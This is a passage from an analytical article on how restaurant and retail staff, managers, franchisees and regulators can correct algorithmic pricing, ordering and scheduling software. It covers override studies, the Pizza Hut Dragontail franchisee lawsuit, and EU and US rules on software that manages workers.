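Some of Garcia's evidence is weak. He points to the value menu that Wendy's launched in January 2026 and to its 2024 plan to test dynamic pricing, which he calls "tantamount to an admission" of price-fixing. A value menu is meant to lower what customers pay. The dynamic-pricing test never took place, and Wendy's planned to persuade franchisees to buy the menu boards, which suggests it could not order them to. The alleged tracking of recommendations is more serious, and if it happened, Wendy's or NCR Voyix should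 have records of it.

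## Who can correct the software

A McDonald's franchisee can reject a recommended price, and a Taco Bell worker can take over an order that the software has misheard. Each correction fixes only that one case, and the software may make the same mistake at another restaurant. Only the supplier can rewrite the software, usually at the brand owner's request, and both see far less of what happens at the counter than franchisees and workers do.

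| | What they can see | What they can change | What a correction costs during a rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member | One order and the customer's reaction | That order | Half a minute of the lane's time, or a remade item |
| Shift manager | The queue, the staff present, what has run out | Who works where, and who stays late | Several minutes away from the line |
| Restaurant owner | The restaurant's sales, wages and refunds | Prices, wages and shift rules, but few of the systems | Little, because the owner usually finds out later |
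| Brand owner | Figures from every restaurant | The supplier, the settings and whether to keep the system | Little on the day, but a chain-wide change takes weeks |
| Supplier | Logs and often recordings | The program | A hasty fix can cause new errors everywhere |
| Regulator | Complaints and any records it demands | What the company must do and pay | Nothing, because a case takes years |

At lunch, a drive-through lane that handles 60 cars an hour serves half a car fewer for every 30 seconds a worker spends fixing an order. If the restaurant keeps $5 of each $10 order after food and franchise fees, a 30-second fix costs it $2.50, about the profit on six ordinary orders. The worker loses no money but faces a line of impatient drivers, so letting a doubtful order through is tempting.

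A shift manager can fix a bad schedule only by moving people around or finding more workers. Ten minutes spent phoning for cover means about three fewer orders if the manager would otherwise have handled 20 an hour. Being one worker short for a two-hour lunch could mean 40 fewer, so the calls are worth making if anyone answers and the labour budget allows it. But head office usually sets that budget. In the study that traced unpredictable hours to head-office decisions like this, store managers posted schedules earlier when researchers asked them to, and many wanted to continue, Equitable Growth reports. Carlos Aramayo, president of the hospitality union UNITE HERE Local 26, told the US Senate that harsh working conditions were management decisions, not "pre-ordained outcomes of the software", Moneywise reports.

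Suppliers can influence decisions that formally belong to the owner. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that companies selling automatic pricing tools to online sellers often warn them against "price wars". These companies may gain from higher prices if they take a share of the revenue, or if sellers who earn more keep paying for the tool. In the paper's experiment, people design their own pricing rules, some after reading such a warning or with a chatbot's advice. Similar on-screen warnings could influence a restaurant owner, even one who is free to reject every recommendation.

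### When managers overrule the software

The largest study of scheduling overrides comes from grocery stores. Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo analysed five years of records from more than 500 stores of one chain, whose software forecasts demand and schedules staff, according to Harvard Business School's *Publications*. Kwon (2024) reports in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* that managers could raise the stores' labour productivity by overriding the software. The managers chose when to override it, so some of the gain may reflect better managers, who might both override more and run better stores.

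Managers may often override scheduling software. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites Harvard scheduling research in which managers changed 84% of 99 million software-generated shifts. Indeavor, which sells scheduling software, blames poor data, such as out-of-date records of who can do which job. Some of the changes may have been as small as moving a start time by 15 minutes. But if managers change that many shifts, the software is producing a first draft, and its schedules alone would be a poor guide to the hours people worked.

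Overrides can also lose money. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, a car-parts retailer tested letting its merchants override a data-driven tool, and their overrides cut profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones, likely because the tool had years of sales data for old products and very little for new ones.

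*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in forecasts at another large retailer. Managers improved on the model when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but made its forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. In a restaurant, that would favour the manager's forecast when a new burger launches or a football match brings in a crowd, and the program's on ordinary days.

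Stock ordering shows how managers might have the wrong incentives. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes store managers who put off orders that an automatic replenishment system recommended, rushed to order when it recommended none, and tended to buy more than it suggested. A manager has good reason to order too much even if the forecast is excellent, because people are more likely to notice when a restaurant runs out of fries on a Saturday than when an extra tray of buns goes in the bin.

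The strongest results for pricing software come from online shops. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) compared algorithmic with manual pricing in experiments lasting four to ten days and covering 6.2 million articles. The algorithm did particularly well in the largest markets, which have the most data, and the company later used it widely in its sales campaigns. A restaurant that sells 300 burgers a week has much less data. Petrol stations are a closer comparison, because a station manager often knows things about the local market that are hard to model. Ningyuan Chen, who studied that case with two colleagues, told the Rotman School of Management that companies need someone with business sense to moderate the software.

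Managers may also override the software's forecast to look skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who each have some private information and also see an algorithm's prediction. Skilled workers sometimes have good reason to depart from the algorithm, so departing from it makes a worker look skilled. Less skilled workers then do it too, even though following the algorithm would give better results. The argument is theoretical and applies only where someone sees whether workers follow the algorithm.

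People seem to adjust once they can see how a program performs. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that demand planners react more strongly to a poor forecast from an AI system than to one from a traditional model, but change the AI system's forecasts less as it improves. In a study that HR Dive describes, participants who could override a system from the start, and who had incentive pay, tried harder to make the right decision. Making participants wait for that option appeared to hurt their motivation.

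None of these studies measured what happens when a company records each override and holds it against the person who made it, as some McDonald's owners fear the company does with prices. Suppose a manager's overrides are right six times in ten, and that each right one earns the restaurant $50 while each wrong one loses $50. The overrides then earn an average of $10 each. If every override counts against the manager, the manager may stop making them, and the restaurant would lose that gain.

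Head office could judge overrides by their results instead, but it would need a lot of them. After 20 overrides, this manager would typically have 12 right, and someone guessing at random would do at least as well a quarter of the time. Evidence builds up much faster across a chain, and it might show which kinds of override improve results. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 American retail chains and found that the features of a schedule that keep workers from quitting vary from place to place. They recommend using that data to help local managers adapt schedules. Head office could then use a record of departures to inform managers as well as to control them.

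### Pizza Hut and Dragontail

Franchisees have the least room to correct software that the brand owner requires them to use. Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs about 111 Pizza Huts in the north-eastern United States, sued the brand in the Texas Business Court on 6 May 2026 over Dragontail, a system that connects the kitchen, the till and outside delivery companies. Yum Brands, then Pizza Hut's owner, had agreed in 2021 to buy the company behind Dragontail for about $72.5 million, according to PPC Land's *Pizza Hut franchisee sues over AI that caused 100m in delivery chaos* (2026).

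Chaac Pizza Northeast has no drivers of its own and relies on DoorDash, a delivery company, to deliver orders from Pizza Hut's website and app. Its *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) describes how managers used to enter each order on a DoorDash tablet and could keep low-rated drivers from collecting it. After Dragontail arrived, DoorDash could see when each pizza went into the oven and when the next would be ready, and drivers waited up to 15 minutes to take several orders at once. Drivers could also see tips and cash payments and turned down orders they didn't like, so replacements arrived long after the pizza was done.

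| Chaac's account | Before Dragontail | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered within 30 minutes | More than 90% | About 50% |
| Time from oven to leaving the building | Under 5 minutes | Up to 20 minutes |
| Sales growth, New York City | 10.19% | −9.78% |
| Sales growth, Maryland and Washington DC | 14.33% | −1.1% |
| Sales growth, Pennsylvania | 7.22% | −0.43% |

In this account, the problem could have arisen without a software malfunction. A driver who waits for a second pizza earns more per trip, but the first customer's pizza arrives cold. Managers could no longer prevent this once they lost control of the tablet, and they could not use another delivery company because Pizza Hut had approved only DoorDash.

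Chaac wants at least $100 million. It blames Dragontail, which it says was the only significant change in its business, but it also says in its petition that Pizza Hut replaced its DoorDash contract with a national one. Pizza Hut's sales had also been weakening since late 2023. That weakness would explain only part of the fall, since sales fell about 1% across the chain in 2025 and about 10% at Chaac's New York restaurants. Chaac also says that it objected to Dragontail, yet discovered only recently that the system had caused its decline. Both can be true if the early objections were about something else. Dragontail reached Chaac's different states at different times, so monthly figures could show whether deliveries slowed in each state just after the system arrived, but the petition doesn't include them.

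The franchise agreement lets Pizza Hut change its requirements using "reasonable business judgment". It also requires franchisees to provide adequate delivery and use the technology Pizza Hut specifies. Chaac argues that a company using reasonable judgment would have paused or adapted Dragontail for an owner with no drivers. The wording gives Pizza Hut some good answers. Pizza Hut must consider the long-term interests of "the System overall", and a program that helped most of some 6,500 restaurants could meet that test while hurting 111. It reserves the right to vary its rules to suit an owner's existing practices but doesn't promise to. The support clause provides only that Pizza Hut "may" offer support.

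Chaac also says the delays left it well short of Pizza Hut's minimum speed standards. One standard requires 40% of orders to arrive within 30 minutes, and by Chaac's figure about 50% still did. The others cover how many orders leave the building within five minutes and how many take more than 45 minutes to arrive, and Chaac gives neither share. It may have missed both, but even if it met them, a fall from excellent to just above the minimum would have greatly damaged its sales.

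Restaurant Business' *Franchisee files lawsuit against Pizza Hut over mandatory tech* reports that Pizza Hut declined to comment in detail when the suit became public. On 8 June the company filed a general denial. Yum announced the sale of Pizza Hut for $2.7 billion that month, according to Food On Demand. Ryan Palmer, a franchise lawyer, told the publication that a ruling would probably clarify how a brand owner must introduce technology, including training and allowances for particular owners, but would not affect its right to impose the technology. Chaac may have difficulty in this court, which consistently refused to rewrite contracts in its May 2026 decisions, according to a summary by Ewing and Michael (2026) in *Business Court*. The court does not appear to have ruled in Chaac's case by early December.

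### Why small errors leave little trace

Chaac had 111 restaurants, delivery records and a contract to sue on, while a customer who gets the wrong burger has only a receipt. Going back inside to complain about a $4 item might take ten minutes, and many people won't bother. If they do, a worker gives them a new burger or a refund, and nobody records whether the error came from the software, the kitchen or the customer. The owner later sees only a total for refunds, and the software supplier may not see even that.

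Crew members know more about the software's mistakes, but they often leave. At the 3.5% monthly quit rate in hotels and food service, a year's resignations equal about 42% of the jobs. A worker may learn that the software drops the second "no onions" in an order, but when that worker quits, the next person has to find it out again. Telling a manager takes time and seldom brings a visible result, because the manager can't change the software either.

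Restaurants in the United States have no general duty to report errors made by AI. They have to report some serious injuries to workers, and health departments investigate outbreaks of food poisoning, but neither process normally covers a wrong order. Most such errors are trivial, but a missed "no cheese" can be dangerous for a customer with a severe milk allergy, and it looks the same in the till records as any other missed change.

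Public databases cannot fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, has entries for the 18,000 cups of water ordered at Taco Bell and for the Kronos scheduling software at Starbucks, both of which had already made national news. The number of entries therefore reflects what amuses or angers reporters and their readers, and a short list is not evidence that the software seldom fails.

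Scheduling errors leave better evidence because workers can photograph the posted schedule, as they did at Chipotle, and Fair Workweek laws give them a place to report violations with those photos. Nothing similar exists for drive-through orders, although a chain could cheaply add a button to the till that marks a correction as the software's mistake.

### Rules on software that manages workers

The European Union's AI Act classes some software for managing workers as high-risk, including systems that make decisions about promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. This probably covers a program that gives the busiest shifts to the fastest workers, but may not cover one that fills shifts using only people's availability. Employers using a high-risk system must put a trained person with real authority in charge of oversight,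 keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's duty to report serious incidents covers events such as deaths, serious injuries and breaches of fundamental rights, so an ordinary cancelled shift would not count.

American rules come mostly from the states. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or terms of employment. It also bans AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the records for four years.

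California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which employers must follow from January 2027, cover software that assigns work or sets pay, but only if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A restaurant avoids the rules if a manager understands the schedule, reviews it and has the authority to change it, but clicking "approve" without looking would not be enough. The rules apply mainly to businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million a year, so the owner of five or six typical McDonald's restaurants would usually be exempt. Illinois's law has no revenue threshold and covers employers with even one worker.

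The labor cost of these duties is affordable. Having a manager on $25 an hour check the software for two hours a week would cost $2,600 a year, about 2% of the profit of a restaurant with $3.4 million in sales and the industry's median margin. That is still unwelcome in a bad year, and more restaurant franchisees went bankrupt in the first months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Restaurant Business.

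Small owners have a harder time getting expertise. The owner didn't write the program, often didn't choose it and may not hold its logs. Even with the logs, one restaurant has too few workers to test for discrimination. Suppose the software gives one group of 15 workers two hours a week less than another group of 15, and individual hours typically vary by eight. Chance would often produce a three-hour gap between the groups, so the owner could not spot the problem in a week's schedule. Across 100 restaurants, chance would typically account for less than 20 minutes, and the two-hour gap would be obvious. The brand owner or the supplier could run that check in an afternoon, but Illinois's notice and discrimination rules put the duty on the employer, which in a franchise is the restaurant's owner.
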